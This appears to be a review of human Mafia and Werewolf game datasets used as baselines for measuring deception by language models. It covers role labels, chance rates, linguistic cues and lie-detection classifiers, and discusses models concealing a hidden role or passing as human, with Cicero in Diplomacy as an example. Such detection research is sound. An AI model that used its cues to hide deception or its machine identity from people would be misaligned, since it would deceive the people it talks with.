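# Human Mafia and Werewolf games as baselines for deception by language models

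## The games, the role labels and three kinds of human baseline

Mafia and Werewolf are party games of hidden roles. A few players, the mafiosi or werewolves, know one another's roles and pretend to belong to the uninformed majority, which tries to identify them by talking and voting. Researchers have collected records of these games for well over a decade because the roles dealt at the start show who had a reason to deceive. They now also use these records to compare large language models with people. When a model plays a mafioso, or reads a finished game to work out who the mafiosi were, researchers can compare its score with a human baseline, the measured result of people doing the same task.

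*Deceivers* are the players with the hidden hostile role, who gain when others hold false beliefs about the roles. The *honest side* is the uninformed majority, who gain by finding the deceivers.

### How a game runs

Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero (2022), in *Putting the Con in Context*, ran a simple text version of Mafia online in which each game had one or two mafiosi and everyone else was a bystander. The game starts at night, when the mafiosi have one minute in a private chatroom to choose a victim. If they disagree, the software picks one of their choices at random. In the morning everyone learns who the victim was. The survivors, including the mafiosi, then talk openly for two and a half minutes and vote. The player with the most votes leaves, and the software announces that player's role. Night and day alternate until either no mafiosi remain and the bystanders win, or the mafiosi equal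 the bystanders in number and the mafia wins. If a game starts with eight bystanders and two mafiosi, and the first three votes all remove bystanders, the mafia wins with two players left on each side, because the three nights have also removed three bystanders.

Werewolf is the same game with a different story and, usually, extra roles with special powers. One Night Ultimate Werewolf compresses it into one night, one discussion and one vote, and adds a complication: roles can change hands. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Discuss Strategically*, describe a version with five players and eight role cards, three of which stay in a pool that belongs to nobody. During the night the roles act in a fixed order:

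- The Werewolves look for each other.
- The Seer looks at one player's card or at two cards in the pool.
- The Robber may swap cards with another player and look at the new one.
- The Troublemaker may swap the cards of two other players without looking at either.
- The Insomniac checks whether their own card has changed.

In the publisher's script, *Basic Narration Example for 5 players*, everyone then nudges their own card with eyes shut, so that a card out of place doesn't reveal that it was swapped. After the discussion, all players vote at once. The player with the most votes dies, and if players tie for the most votes, they all die. Nobody dies if no one gets more than one vote. The village wins if at least one Werewolf dies, or if all the Werewolf cards were in the pool and nobody dies. The Werewolves win if at least one player holds a Werewolf card and no Werewolf dies.

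With no second day, there are no earlier votes to study, so players rely heavily on discussion. Jin and colleagues analysed its effect in a game with two Werewolves and one Robber. If nobody may speak, the Robber's best strategy is to swap cards with a randomly chosen Werewolf and vote for that player, which always wins. With discussion, the Robber's expected payoff at the vote, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, depends only on α, the probability that the two Werewolves assign to the Robber not having swapped cards. It does not depend on what the Robber actually did during the night. In the equilibria they found, where α lies between 1/4 and 1/2, the payoff is 1 + 1/(2α) − 1/(4α²), which rises from −1 at α = 1/4 to 1 at α = 1/2.

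### Why the deal matters

Records of everyday lying seldom show which statements were lies. *In Search of a Gold Standard in Studies of Deception* (Gokhman, Hancock and colleagues, 2012) reviews the usual ways of finding out. People who keep diaries of their lies under-report them and forget the wording. Recording a conversation and asking the speakers to mark their own lies afterwards solves the memory problem, but the researcher has to trust the speakers to admit their lies. Outside judges are unreliable too, since people are often no better than chance at spotting lies. Experiments that tempt students to cheat on a quiz and then ask them about it produce lies that the researcher can verify, but very few of them. Verifiable lies with serious consequences are even scarcer, and *Building a Data Collection for Deception Research* (Fitzpatrick and Bachenko, 2012) argues that this shortage has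 held the field back.

Asking people whether a message is deceptive as they send it helps a little. *What Words Do We Use to Lie?* (2017) used data from a texting application that did this. Senders reported at least one lie in 351 of 1,703 conversations, but there is no way to know how many lies they didn't report.

Roles in Mafia and Werewolf are dealt at random before anyone speaks, and the cards or the software keep a record of them, so researchers don't need confessions to identify the deceivers. This record is the *role label*. Over many games, random assignment spreads practised liars, talkative players and nervous beginners evenly across both sides, so a consistent difference between how deceivers and honest players talk suggests an effect of the role rather than of the kind of person who holds it. Laboratory studies get the same benefit by ordering randomly chosen participants to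 lie, but Gokhman and colleagues note that such participants are acting out a lie at the request of an authority. Mafia's rules permit lying without requiring it, so the mafiosi decide for themselves whether to lie, when, and about what.

### Falsehoods, lies and deception

A role label identifies a player with a motive to deceive, but not which of that player's sentences were lies, or whether any were. Ibraheem and colleagues define a *falsehood* as a statement that is not true, a *lie* as a statement that the speaker does not believe, and *deception* as convincing another person to hold a false belief. Falsehoods and lies are properties of statements, whereas the intent to deceive is a property of the speaker.

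*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) defines deception differently, calling a statement deceptive when it misrepresents its author's belief, whether or not the statement is true. In the paper's example, a person who does not believe that the Earth revolves around the Sun writes that it does, to seem informed. The statement is true but deceptive by this definition. Ibraheem and colleagues would call it a lie, and it leaves a reader who already knew some astronomy with no false belief. Detectors that do well under the two definitions may therefore be detecting different things.

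A mafioso can deceive the other players without lying or saying anything false. For example, "Bianca was very quick to vote yesterday" may be accurate and sincere, but it still deceives the table if it gets Bianca eliminated as a suspected mafioso. Three of the 87 mafiosi in the games that Ibraheem and colleagues analysed never typed a word in the open discussion. The role label still marks them as deceivers, which is correct for *role detection*, the task of judging which players are deceivers, but makes the label poorly suited to training a lie detector on single sentences.

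A bystander might announce "I'm mafia" as a joke or to see who reacts. The statement is a lie, and it deceives anyone who believes it, but the role label still classes the speaker as honest. Deceivers can also make false confessions. Some One Night games include a minion, who is not a werewolf but, according to txwerewolves' *Playing the Game*, wins with the werewolf team even after being voted out. The minion therefore has good reason to look like a werewolf.

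One Night raises a third problem, because players' roles can change without their knowledge. Suppose the Troublemaker swaps a Villager's card with a Werewolf's. Each player now belongs to the team of the new card, but neither knows it. If the original Villager says "I'm a villager", the claim is false but sincere, while the original Werewolf would be lying by saying the same thing, even though it is now true. In *Werewolf Among Us* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2022), annotators therefore recorded each player's starting and ending roles separately. In the game the paper uses as an illustration, the Troublemaker and the Robber between them moved all four players' cards. The ending role decides who wins, but the starting role is usually the better guide to what a player was trying to hide, except for players such as the Robber and the Insomniac, who get to see their new card. A study that used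 the ending role as its label would count some players who sincerely believed they were villagers as deceivers.

### Labels on players and labels on messages

*Diplomacy* (2020), a dataset by Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, labels individual messages rather than players' roles. It contains 17,289 messages from twelve games of the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players, each in charge of a European power before the First World War, negotiate in private and make and break alliances. No player has a fixed hostile role. Senders marked whether each message was truthful, and receivers marked whether they believed it. In one exchange, Russia proposes an alliance to Turkey and several turns later apologises for the betrayal. The Russian player had marked the proposal as a lie, and the Turkish player had marked it as true.

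These labels show which messages are lies and whether the lies worked, which role labels can't show. But they rely on the sender's own report, and lies are rare. *UNIDECOR* (2023), which puts many deception datasets into one format, reports that less than 5% of Diplomacy messages are labeled as intended or perceived lies. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) sorted the lies by type and found that deceptive moves, the type it focused on, made up fewer than 1.7% of all messages. Mafia records give every player's role with certainty but don't label individual sentences. A model's score on one kind of record therefore can't substitute for its score on the other.

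### Three baselines that can come apart

"As good as a human at Mafia" can mean three different things, and each needs its own human baseline.

A model that draws the deceiver's role tries to avoid suspicion. The human baseline for hiding a role is how often people in that role avoid suspicion under the same rules and against comparable opponents.

In *role detection*, a model tries to name the deceivers, either as a player or by reading a record of the game. The human baseline is how often people name them correctly from the same information.

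*Passing as human.* In *mixed play*, a model plays among people, who try to tell which player is the machine. This judgement, called *machine identification*, is separate from judging who is mafia. The baseline is how often players mistake a real person for a machine.

For a model that has drawn a mafioso's role, the first and third baselines give four possible outcomes:

| | Players take it for a person | Players spot it as a machine |
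|---|---|---|
| **Players do not suspect it of being mafia** | It hides both its role and what it is | Its style gives it away as a machine, but the table thinks it is an innocent one |
| **Players suspect it of being mafia** | It comes across as a person who is lying | It hides neither, and the vote against it may be for either reason |

The bottom right cell is hard for researchers to interpret. If people vote out whichever player they think is a machine, a model's survival rate measures how human it sounds and is weak evidence of how well it conceals a role. Researchers can check for this by giving the same model a bystander's role. If players eliminate it just as often, their suspicion does not depend on its role.

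Diplomacy offers some evidence that people's suspicion of a machine does not match how often it deceives them. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) studied twenty-four games with Cicero, an AI system that combines a language model with a planning module. The human players marked 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero as lies, against 7.1% of those from other people, although the researchers detected more broken commitments by the humans. Suspicion was also a poor guide to lies between humans, with receivers correctly identifying five lies in 2,276 messages.

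People also lied more to Cicero, by their own account, in 273 messages against 45 to other humans. The paper divides both counts by all 7,395 messages that humans sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%, but most of those messages went to Cicero. If the total includes the 2,276 messages between humans, the rates per message are closer to 5.3% and 2.0%, a smaller but still clear gap. All of this evidence comes from a game without fixed roles, so it makes the separation in the table plausible for Mafia but doesn't measure it there.

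### What guessing would score

Every result on role detection needs to be compared with a *chance rate*, the score that random guessing would get. A detector is a trained classifier or a prompted language model that reads the record of a game and names the likely deceivers. Its *single-match accuracy* is the share of games in which it names at least one deceiver, and its *exact-match accuracy* is the share in which it names them all. Suppose a game has ten players and two deceivers, close to the average of 9.57 players and 1.98 mafiosi in the games of Ibraheem and colleagues. There are C(10,2) = 45 possible pairs of players, of which C(8,2) = 28 contain no deceiver. A random pair therefore includes at least one deceiver with probability 1 − 28/45 = 37.8%, and it is exactly right with probability 1/45 = 2.2%. A score of 40% is thus barely above chance for single-match accuracy but 18 times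 the chance rate for exact-match accuracy.

The rates also depend on where the guesser sits. A bystander can rule themselves out, and so can anyone whom the mafia has already killed:

| Who is guessing | Candidates | One name is right | At least one of two | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reader, all ten players | 10 | 20.0% | 37.8% | 2.2% |
| Bystander at the first vote | 8 | 25.0% | 46.4% | 3.6% |
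| Bystander at the second vote, after a wrong first one | 6 | 33.3% | 60.0% | 6.7% |

In One Night, even the number of deceivers is uncertain. In a five-player game with eight cards, two of them Werewolves, both Werewolf cards end up in the three-card pool in 3 of 28 deals (10.7%), and exactly one player is a Werewolf in 53.6% of deals.

Three other measures are common in this research. *Accuracy* is the share of players a detector assigns to the correct side. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of players named as deceivers who are deceivers, and recall is the share of deceivers the detector names. The *area under the curve*, or AUC, is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen deceiver as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest player. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

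Accuracy is misleading when few players are deceivers. At the ten-player table, which has two deceivers, a detector that calls everyone honest is 80% accurate but finds neither of them, while one that names two players at random averages 68%. Ibraheem and colleagues tested their classifiers on 39 players, ten of them mafiosi, and the best two reached an accuracy of 0.74. Labelling all 39 players as bystanders would also score 0.74 (29/39). The classifiers' advantage appears only in F1 for the mafia class, where they scored 0.50 and random guessing scored 0.26.

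F1 is also flawed, because it can reward a detector for naming too many people. At the same table, two random names score an average F1 of 0.20, while accusing all ten players scores 0.33. The same problem affects Lai and colleagues' predictions of which player would vote for which. Their model's F1 was 32.7%, compared with 28.6% for random prediction, but predicting a vote for every pair would score roughly 33%, because about a fifth of the pairs were real votes. The model's AUC was 54.7%.

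## Written records of human games and what the wording gives away

In a written game, deceivers don't have to control their voice or face, and anyone trying to identify them has little evidence except wording and votes. Written games are also the easiest to compare with language models, which can take the transcripts as input unchanged. The main collections differ in ways that could affect how deceivers write, including how long players have to compose a message and what they gain by winning.

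### Where the text comes from

*Cues to Deception in Online Chinese Groups* (Zhou and Sung, 2008) compared deceivers with honest players on a large Chinese website. According to *The Mafiascum Dataset* (de Ruiter and Kachergis, 2018), the study covered 1,192 games, each with six to eight players and one deceiver. Players had three minutes to settle each elimination and had to stay in the chat room throughout.

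Pak and Zhou (2011) used data from the website epicmafia.com. According to Ibraheem and colleagues, the study used social network analysis to look for deceivers, which examines the links between players rather than their wording. Epicmafia would be an awkward source for a study of wording because its games have many special roles, and a player with such a role often does best to announce it at once. If nobody disputes the claim, the player is almost certainly honest. A classifier could score well by spotting undisputed claims without learning anything about how deceivers write.

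De Ruiter and Kachergis built their corpus from Mafiascum, a forum that opened in 2002. A day in a Mafiascum game usually lasts two weeks, and players should post at least every 48 hours. Anyone who drops out gets a replacement, who must first read the whole game. The researchers took their games from an archive that allows only a limited set of well-known roles, and they merged each player's posts from a game into one document. Players stop pretending once they are out, so the researchers deleted all posts after the final vote count and each player's last 24 hours of posts. They also dropped documents under 50 words and those by "serial killers", who play for neither side. This left 9,676 documents from 685 games.

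Ibraheem and colleagues recruited 460 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They watched an instructional video, passed a quiz on the rules and played under invented names. They received $2.50 for finishing, plus $5 an hour while waiting for others to arrive. Neither payment depended on winning, and players who were eliminated went straight to the end and collected their fee. A mafioso therefore had little at stake, probably less than on a forum where people spend weeks on a game they chose to join.

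| | Chinese website | Mafiascum | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 1,192 | 685 | 44 |
| Deceivers | One among 6–8 players | 2,237 of 9,676 documents (23%) | 87 of 421 players (21%) |
| Time for one day's discussion | 3 minutes | Usually two weeks | 2.5 minutes |
| Players | Volunteers | Volunteers, mostly not new to the forum | Paid recruits |
| Language | Chinese | English | English |
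| Amount of text | Short chat messages | 3,940 words per document on average | 2,162 chat messages in all |
| Label | Player's role | Player's role | Player's role |

*The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (Borgese, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) converts 41 public datasets, including the Mafiascum and Mechanical Turk records, to a common format that marks every entry as truthful or deceptive. These labels are convenient but easy to misread here, because a mafioso's messages are not all lies. The archive grades datasets by how far researchers can trust their labels. Mafia records fit its description of "clear but not verifiable", the grade for experiments where researchers assign people to deceive but can't check individual statements.

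### Which cues held up on the forum

De Ruiter and Kachergis started from a 2015 meta-analysis by Hauch and colleagues, which pooled 44 studies of 79 linguistic cues to deception. In those studies, deceivers tended to write less and to use fewer different words. They expressed more negative emotion, said "I" less and "you" and "they" more, and gave fewer sensory details. From the significant results, de Ruiter and Kachergis derived 18 features that a program can compute for each document. Most are the share of words in a category, such as first-person pronouns or words about thinking. They added two features specific to forums, average post length and posts per day.

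Only six of the 18 features differed significantly between mafiosi and townsfolk, and four of those six pointed the opposite way from the meta-analysis:

| Cue | Deceivers in earlier studies | Deceivers on Mafiascum | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Shorter | Shorter | 0.453 |
| Third-person pronouns | More | More | 0.533 |
| Second-person pronouns | More | Fewer | 0.476 |
| "But" | Fewer, as part of a wider group of words | More | 0.543 |
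| Sensory words | Fewer | More | 0.520 |
| Quantifiers, such as "many" | Fewer | More | 0.532 |

An AUC above 0.5 means that mafiosi score higher on the feature, but all six values are too close to 0.5 to help a player much. With nearly 10,000 documents, even an AUC of 0.514 is statistically significant.

The caption to the paper's table of cues reverses the directions shown here, with values below 0.5 meaning heavier use by deceivers. This appears to be a mistake, since the paper's discussion follows the directions shown here. The analysis of the same corpus in *UNIDECOR* agrees with the discussion, as "she" and "he" correlated very slightly with deception (0.04) and "you" with honesty (0.03).

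Several textbook signs of lying didn't separate the roles. First-person pronouns, "not", anger words and negative emotion words all had AUCs between 0.496 and 0.499, where 0.5 is chance. Word length and variety of vocabulary didn't separate the roles either. Mafiosi used "but" more often than the other side, while both sides used "or" at the same rate, although earlier studies had counted the two words together as "exclusive words".

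The forum-specific features showed a clearer pattern. Mafiosi wrote longer posts (AUC 0.552) but fewer of them (0.453), so their daily word count was about the same as everyone else's. De Ruiter and Kachergis suggest that mafiosi may wait to hear a sincere opinion before giving their own, or may fear that any post will attract attention. Townsfolk know their thoughts are genuine, so they can post them immediately. The researchers interpret mafiosi's more frequent use of "but" and third-person pronouns as a sign of persuasion. Mafiosi have to build a case against somebody rather than invent an account of past events.

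Verbal cues to deception may also weaken as players gain experience. A Mafiascum member found that newcomers who opened a game by greeting everyone were significantly more likely to be mafia. De Ruiter and Kachergis could not reproduce this in their corpus, where most players were not new and generic greetings were much rarer.

### A classifier for forum posts

Hand-picked features miss whatever the researchers didn't think to count, so De Ruiter and Kachergis also used word vectors. These are lists of 300 numbers learned from large collections of text, in which words with similar uses get similar numbers. The researchers averaged the vectors for all the words in a document, reducing thousands of words to 300 numbers. They tried two sets of vectors, FastText and GloVe. FastText builds vectors from parts of words, so it can handle misspellings and forum slang. The version of GloVe they used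 only has vectors for whole words, and they had to discard any word it didn't contain. Averaging loses word order with either set, which means "I trust Anna, not Ben" and "I trust Ben, not Anna" give exactly the same result.

The classifier was a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each number and combines the weighted numbers into a probability that the author is mafia. Because townsfolk outnumber mafiosi by more than three to one, the researchers gave mafia documents extra weight in training. They also weighted each document by the logarithm of its word count, so a document of 10,000 words counted twice as much as one of 100. They trained and tested the classifier on twenty different splits of the data.

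In the revised version of the paper, the hand-picked features alone gave an AUC of 0.566 and the FastText vectors alone gave 0.578. Together they reached 0.593, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.579 to 0.606. None of the feature sets was significantly better than another. The combined classifier's average precision was 0.286, compared with about 0.23 for a random order, which is the share of mafia documents. Average precision is calculated by ranking all documents from most to least suspicious and averaging the precision at each mafia document.

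The AUC was generally higher for longer documents, but it did not rise steadily. It was 0.547 for documents under 1,000 words and 0.678 for those between 5,000 and 8,999, then fell to 0.587 in the next band, which held only 310 documents, and was 0.623 for the longest. The paper's abstract gives an AUC of 0.68 and an average precision of 0.39 for documents of over 5,000 words, but those figures match the band from 5,000 to 6,999 words. For all 2,401 documents of at least 5,000 words, the detailed results show a lower AUC of 0.651 and a lower average precision of 0.344.

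A more powerful model did no better on the same corpus. *UNIDECOR* reports that a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model from 2019, scored an F1 of 0 for deceivers. Its accuracy was 0.77, which is the share of honest documents. The paper attributes this to the uneven classes and the length of the documents, which average nearly 4,700 tokens (words and punctuation marks). RoBERTa accepts about 512 tokens at a time, so it would typically have missed most of the text. Its failure therefore doesn't show that the text contains no signs of deception.

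Classifiers generally do better on other kinds of deception. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled 3,653 models from 97 datasets and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% with equal numbers of truthful and deceptive texts. If a classifier's scores follow a normal distribution, the Mafiascum AUC of 0.593 corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 57%, and the 0.651 for long documents to about 61%. Much of the wider research uses fake reviews and other fabrications, in which the whole text is false. A mafioso's document may be mostly sincere commentary with a few misleading suggestions, so one would expect a weaker signal.

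Loconte and colleagues also found that moving to embeddings, which include word vectors, and to large language models had not raised accuracy. When 90% of texts belong to one class, the average model's predicted accuracy was 83.6%, below the 90% that always choosing the larger class would give.

### Three classifiers for brief chat

Ibraheem and colleagues had far less text to work with, so they adapted language models already trained on general English. They trained on 39 games and tested on the other five, using only the open daytime discussion. They left out anyone who never spoke, since almost all silent players were bystanders. Some of these players had no chance to speak, because the mafia kills someone on the first night, before any open discussion. This may account for up to 44 of the 69 silent bystanders.

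**Standard classification** joins all of one player's messages and gives them to BERT, a pre-trained model that the researchers fine-tuned to estimate the probability that the writer is a mafioso. The method did worse when the researchers included the full transcript.

**Utterance classification** gives another copy of BERT one message together with everything said before it. In training, each message appears twice, once with its speaker labeled as a mafioso and once as a bystander, and the model learns which label is correct. To judge a player, the researchers average the predicted mafia probabilities over all of that player's messages. The model could beat guessing just by using how late in the game a message comes, because mafiosi make up a growing share of the people still talking as bystanders die.

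**Utterance generation** works backwards, from roles to words. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to produce the next message from the preceding conversation and the speaker's role. Once trained, it can also give the probability of a message that somebody really wrote. To judge a player, the researchers run it twice over that player's messages, first with the player marked as a mafioso and then as a bystander. Multiplying the probabilities in each run gives two likelihoods, L(mafia) and L(bystander), and Bayes' rule combines them with the share of mafiosi among players, P(mafia):

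P(mafia | game) = P(mafia) × L(mafia) ÷ [P(mafia) × L(mafia) + P(bystander) × L(bystander)]

Suppose two players in ten are mafiosi, and a mafioso is 1.5 times as likely as a bystander to write each of the messages a player sends. After three such messages, the probability that the player is a mafioso rises from 20% to 46%, and after six it is 74%. For a talkative player, the probability can therefore end up close to 0% or 100%. The calculation also assumes that this player's role does not affect what others write. In a real game it does, because a mafioso may avoid accusing a partner, and the method does not use that evidence.

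The researchers then labelled the ten players with the highest probabilities as mafiosi, because they knew that the five test games contained ten. The last row and the first column of figures below follow from their results by arithmetic:

| Method | Mafiosi among the ten named | Accuracy | F1 for mafia | Average rank among all 39 | Average rank within a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 2.6 expected | 0.62 | 0.26 | 19.0 | 3.4 |
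| Standard classification | 4 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 17.9 | 3.0 |
| Utterance classification | 5 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 14.5 | 1.8 |
| Utterance generation | 5 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 11.4 | 2.0 |
| Perfect detector | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The gap between 0.69 and 0.74 comes from correctly identifying one more mafioso, and calling everyone a bystander would also score 0.74. The F1 of 0.50 does show some skill, but the sample is tiny. Someone who picked ten of the 39 names at random would find at least five mafiosi about 5.6% of the time and at least four about 21%.

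Average rank is a fairer measure than accuracy or F1. The researchers sort players from most to least suspicious and take the average position of the real mafiosi, apparently counting from zero. A detector that gives everyone the same low probability gains nothing, because it produces no useful order. Rank also uses the whole list, so placing a mafioso eleventh counts as a smaller error than placing them last, whereas accuracy and F1 treat the two the same. It also suits the game, where bystanders have to choose one player to vote out and can't declare everybody innocent.

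Converted to AUC, the ranks among all 39 players give about 0.54 for standard classification, 0.66 for utterance classification and 0.76 for utterance generation. With so few players, the standard error around chance is about 0.11, so only utterance generation is clearly better than guessing on this measure, and that result comes from only five games. Within single games, utterance classification does slightly better, but the difference of 0.2 amounts to two places in total across ten mafiosi. These results are too weak to show which of the two utterance methods is better.

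To see what GPT-2 had learned, the researchers had it write lines for each role. They noticed four apparent habits and counted them by hand in five training games. On average, each mafioso mentioned other players 2.00 times, compared with 1.06 for each bystander. Mafiosi also proposed someone for elimination more often than bystanders (1.30 times against 0.65) and more often asked whom to eliminate (0.40 against 0.10). Bystanders expressed confusion 0.27 times each, and mafiosi never did.

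These are counts per player, and across the whole corpus, mafiosi who spoke at all averaged 9.2 messages, compared with 5.3 for bystanders. Most of the difference in mentions and accusations could therefore come from mafiosi writing more. The figure for asking whom to eliminate rests on about four questions. The result for confusion is more interesting because mafiosi never expressed it, although players who write more should have more occasions to do so.

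In one test game, GPT-2 ranked the two mafiosi second and third out of ten players by how likely they were to be mafia. It ranked a bystander who kept naming and accusing other people first, with a probability of 0.98. An honest player who hunts hard for the mafia can write much like a mafioso trying to get somebody else eliminated.

### How far the cues agree

Results differ across the collections on whether deceivers write more or less than other players. Zhou and Sung found that deceivers communicated less on the Chinese website. On Mechanical Turk, mafiosi wrote more, partly because they tended to survive longer in games they usually won. *Investigating the Behavior of Malicious Actors Through the Game of Mafia*, another study of text games, also found that the mafia spoke more, even though talkative players tended to be eliminated. On Mafiascum, the daily word count was the same for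 both roles.

*Following Linguistic Footprints* summarizes a series of laboratory experiments in which researchers usually told one randomly chosen member of an online group to mislead the others. Deceptive messages in these experiments were longer and less varied in vocabulary than truthful ones, whereas deceivers on the Chinese website wrote less and used a more varied vocabulary. The difference in length may explain part of the difference in vocabulary, because longer texts repeat more words. If the researchers measured variety as the share of distinct words, it would tend to fall as length rose.

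Zhou and Sung attribute their unusual results to culture and to the difference between chat and email. De Ruiter and Kachergis suggest another explanation, that the honest players' interest matters as much as the deceivers' behaviour. People who visit a Mafia website for fun want to catch the mafia and talk a lot, while students in a compulsory experiment who don't know that anyone may be lying to them have less reason to talk. The Mechanical Turk games fit this explanation fairly well, since their bystanders were paid whether or not they found the mafia. But the explanation is still a guess, because no study has varied the players' interest while keeping the format fixed.

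Simpler language has more support as a cue to deception. Deceivers' messages were less complex on the Chinese website and in the laboratory, and mafiosi wrote shorter sentences on Mafiascum, although their words were no shorter. Talk about other players is another possible cue, seen in the third-person pronouns on the forum and the accusations on Mechanical Turk, subject to the doubt about how much mafiosi wrote overall. Neither cue is likely to carry over to every kind of deception. *UNIDECOR* compared 14 deception datasets and found no linguistic cue that was consistent across them.

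Text length is the most obvious cue that could mislead comparisons with language models. Judged by length alone, a model that writes a lot would look honest by the standards of players on the Chinese website and deceptive by those of players on Mechanical Turk. Researchers who want to know whether a model writes like a human deceiver therefore need human games with the same format and similar stakes.

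## Spoken and filmed games: voice, movement and persuasion

Players who meet in person hear one another hesitate and interrupt, and they see who looks at whom. Several groups of researchers have recorded such games to learn whether these signals reveal deceivers, or at least help a machine follow the conversation. In an early attempt in 2010, Chittaranjan and Hung built a model that, according to Lai and colleagues, predicted the outcomes of Werewolf games from how players spoke and interrupted each other. Later datasets add faces, gestures and full transcripts. Some label each player's role, some label the kind of argument a player is making, and a few label individual statements as true or false.

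### Six kinds of persuasion

*Werewolf Among Us*, the dataset by Lai and colleagues, contains 199 filmed games of four to six players. Ego4D, a large research collection of everyday video, supplied 40 games of One Night Ultimate Werewolf and eight of The Resistance: Avalon. In Avalon, players vote on who goes on each quest, and a hidden minority tries to make the quests fail. The other 151 are One Night games from YouTube. The researchers used footage from cameras facing the table so that every player was in view. A commercial service transcribed the speech, and annotators corrected the words and the speakers' names.

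Three annotators then labelled 26,647 utterances for six persuasion strategies. They could give one utterance several labels. For example, "I'm a villager and she is the werewolf" is both an identity declaration and an accusation. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The last column shows how well the fullest version of one model, RoBERTa, predicted each label. In each pair of figures, the first is for Ego4D and the second is for YouTube.

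| Strategy | Example | Times used | Agreement | Model's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity declaration | "I was a villager" | 1,359 | 0.90 / 0.87 | 82.7% / 83.7% |
| Accusation | "So James might be the werewolf." | 3,499 | 0.74 / 0.67 | 58.5% / 67.4% |
| Interrogation | "Who did you rob?" | 4,102 | 0.80 / 0.90 | 83.8% / 89.8% |
| Call for action | "Let's kill Sukeshi." | 1,399 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 46.1% / 78.5% |
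| Defense | "I'm not the werewolf." | 3,266 | 0.62 / 0.80 | 35.4% / 48.2% |
| Evidence | "If you swapped these two, he is not the werewolf." | 2,229 | 0.75 / 0.60 | 53.4% / 60.4% |

Roughly half of the Ego4D utterances used no strategy, compared with 37.9% of those from YouTube, where the players knew the game better and chatted less about other things.

The researchers fine-tuned three text models on these labels: BERT, RoBERTa and a version of BERT that predicts all six strategies together. They then tried adding the five preceding utterances, the video, or both to the input. They took 32 video frames from the seconds around each utterance and passed them through an existing network trained to recognise human actions. They did not train that network further because doing so made some results worse.

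Video helped only slightly. When the models already had the preceding utterances, adding video raised their average F1 by between 0 and 1.4 percentage points. The best average was 71.3% on YouTube, reached with video, and 61.0% on Ego4D, which one model also reached without video. Some of these gains are no larger than the variation between training runs. Video was most useful for identifying accusations, questions and calls for action, probably because people point, turn their heads or raise their hands while speaking. The gains also transferred poorly to a different dataset. When the researchers trained on YouTube and tested on Ego4D, adding video lowered the average F1 of RoBERTa by 3.0 points and that of BERT by 0.8, though it raised the third model's by 1.1. The two datasets differ in camera positions and lighting, but people's wording is much the same in both.

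The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on the text alone, without fine-tuning. With five worked examples in its prompt, it averaged 47.0% on Ego4D and 49.6% on YouTube.

None of these scores measures lie detection. "I'm not the werewolf" counts as a defense whether a villager or a werewolf says it, so a model could label every utterance correctly and still be unable to identify the deceivers.

### From arguments to votes

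Lai and colleagues also used the labels to predict how games would end. One Night has only one vote, so the winner can be worked out from who votes for whom. For every ordered pair of players, a logistic regression predicted whether the first (the voter) would vote for the second (the candidate). Its input for each pair was 26 numbers: seven for the mix of strategies in the voter's speech, counting "no strategy" as one of them, seven for the same mix in the candidate's speech, and twelve for the voter's starting role.

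The model barely beat chance, and removing the voter's role lowered its AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, to 54.6%. The candidate's behaviour carried more weight in the model than the voter's, and offering evidence was the strongest sign that a candidate would avoid a vote. Both patterns are plausible, but a model this weak is poor evidence for them. The inputs also leave out what players said, so votes may still be predictable from the conversation. Predicting votes better would not amount to detecting roles, because players often vote for the wrong person.

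### Faces in twelve-player games

To find signs of lying in the face, researchers need to know when someone is lying. In *Development of a Chinese werewolf deception database*, Yang, You and colleagues (2023) filmed students playing Werewolf in groups of twelve. Each group had four werewolves, four ordinary villagers and four "gods", villagers with special powers such as checking another player's role or using poison. The werewolves won by killing all the gods or all the ordinary villagers. Players spoke in turn, and anyone who gave a foolproof performance in a round earned an extra 10 yuan. The researchers also filmed people in a compulsory drug treatment centre, who played in groups of six to eight, and many of them learned the game for the study.

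Three coders who knew every player's role cut the footage into clips. They classed a clip as truthful if what the player said matched the player's role, and as a lie if it didn't. This rule works well when a werewolf claims to be a villager, but it is harder to apply when a player voices a suspicion or asks a question, since neither needs to mention the speaker's own role.

The coders collected about 981 clips, 470 of them deceptive. They joined each player's lies into one video and their truthful statements into another, which gave 168 videos of 84 people (58 students and 26 people in drug treatment). Researchers can therefore compare each person's lies with the same person's truthful statements, which helps them avoid mistaking a naturally expressive face for a sign of deception.

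Yang and colleagues used a program to measure 18 facial movements in every frame and compared how often and how strongly each player made them when lying and when telling the truth. Among the students, six of the roughly 36 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, where about two would be expected by chance. Only one, for a movement that raises the upper lip, remained significant under a stricter threshold. The researchers found no significant differences among the people in drug treatment, but they had far less footage of them.

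The remaining effect was 0.45 standard deviations. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about two students in three would show the effect in the usual direction. That is too unreliable to identify an individual liar. The measure also compares a player's lies with the same player's truthful statements, which someone meeting a stranger cannot do. The study did not test whether facial movements could be used to classify the videos as lies or truths, so it gives no accuracy to compare with a model's.

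### Spies and villagers

A larger set of recordings comes from a project on trust and deception in groups. Spitzley, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic measures of personality in group discussions*, describe 96 games with 695 participants, recorded between 2016 and 2018 at universities in the United States, Israel, Singapore, Hong Kong, Fiji and Zambia. The researchers called the game Mafia, but it plays more like The Resistance, the board game on which Avalon is based. Each game had five to eight players, who sat in front of tablets with cameras. Groups of five or six had two spies, larger groups had three, and the spies knew who the other spies were.

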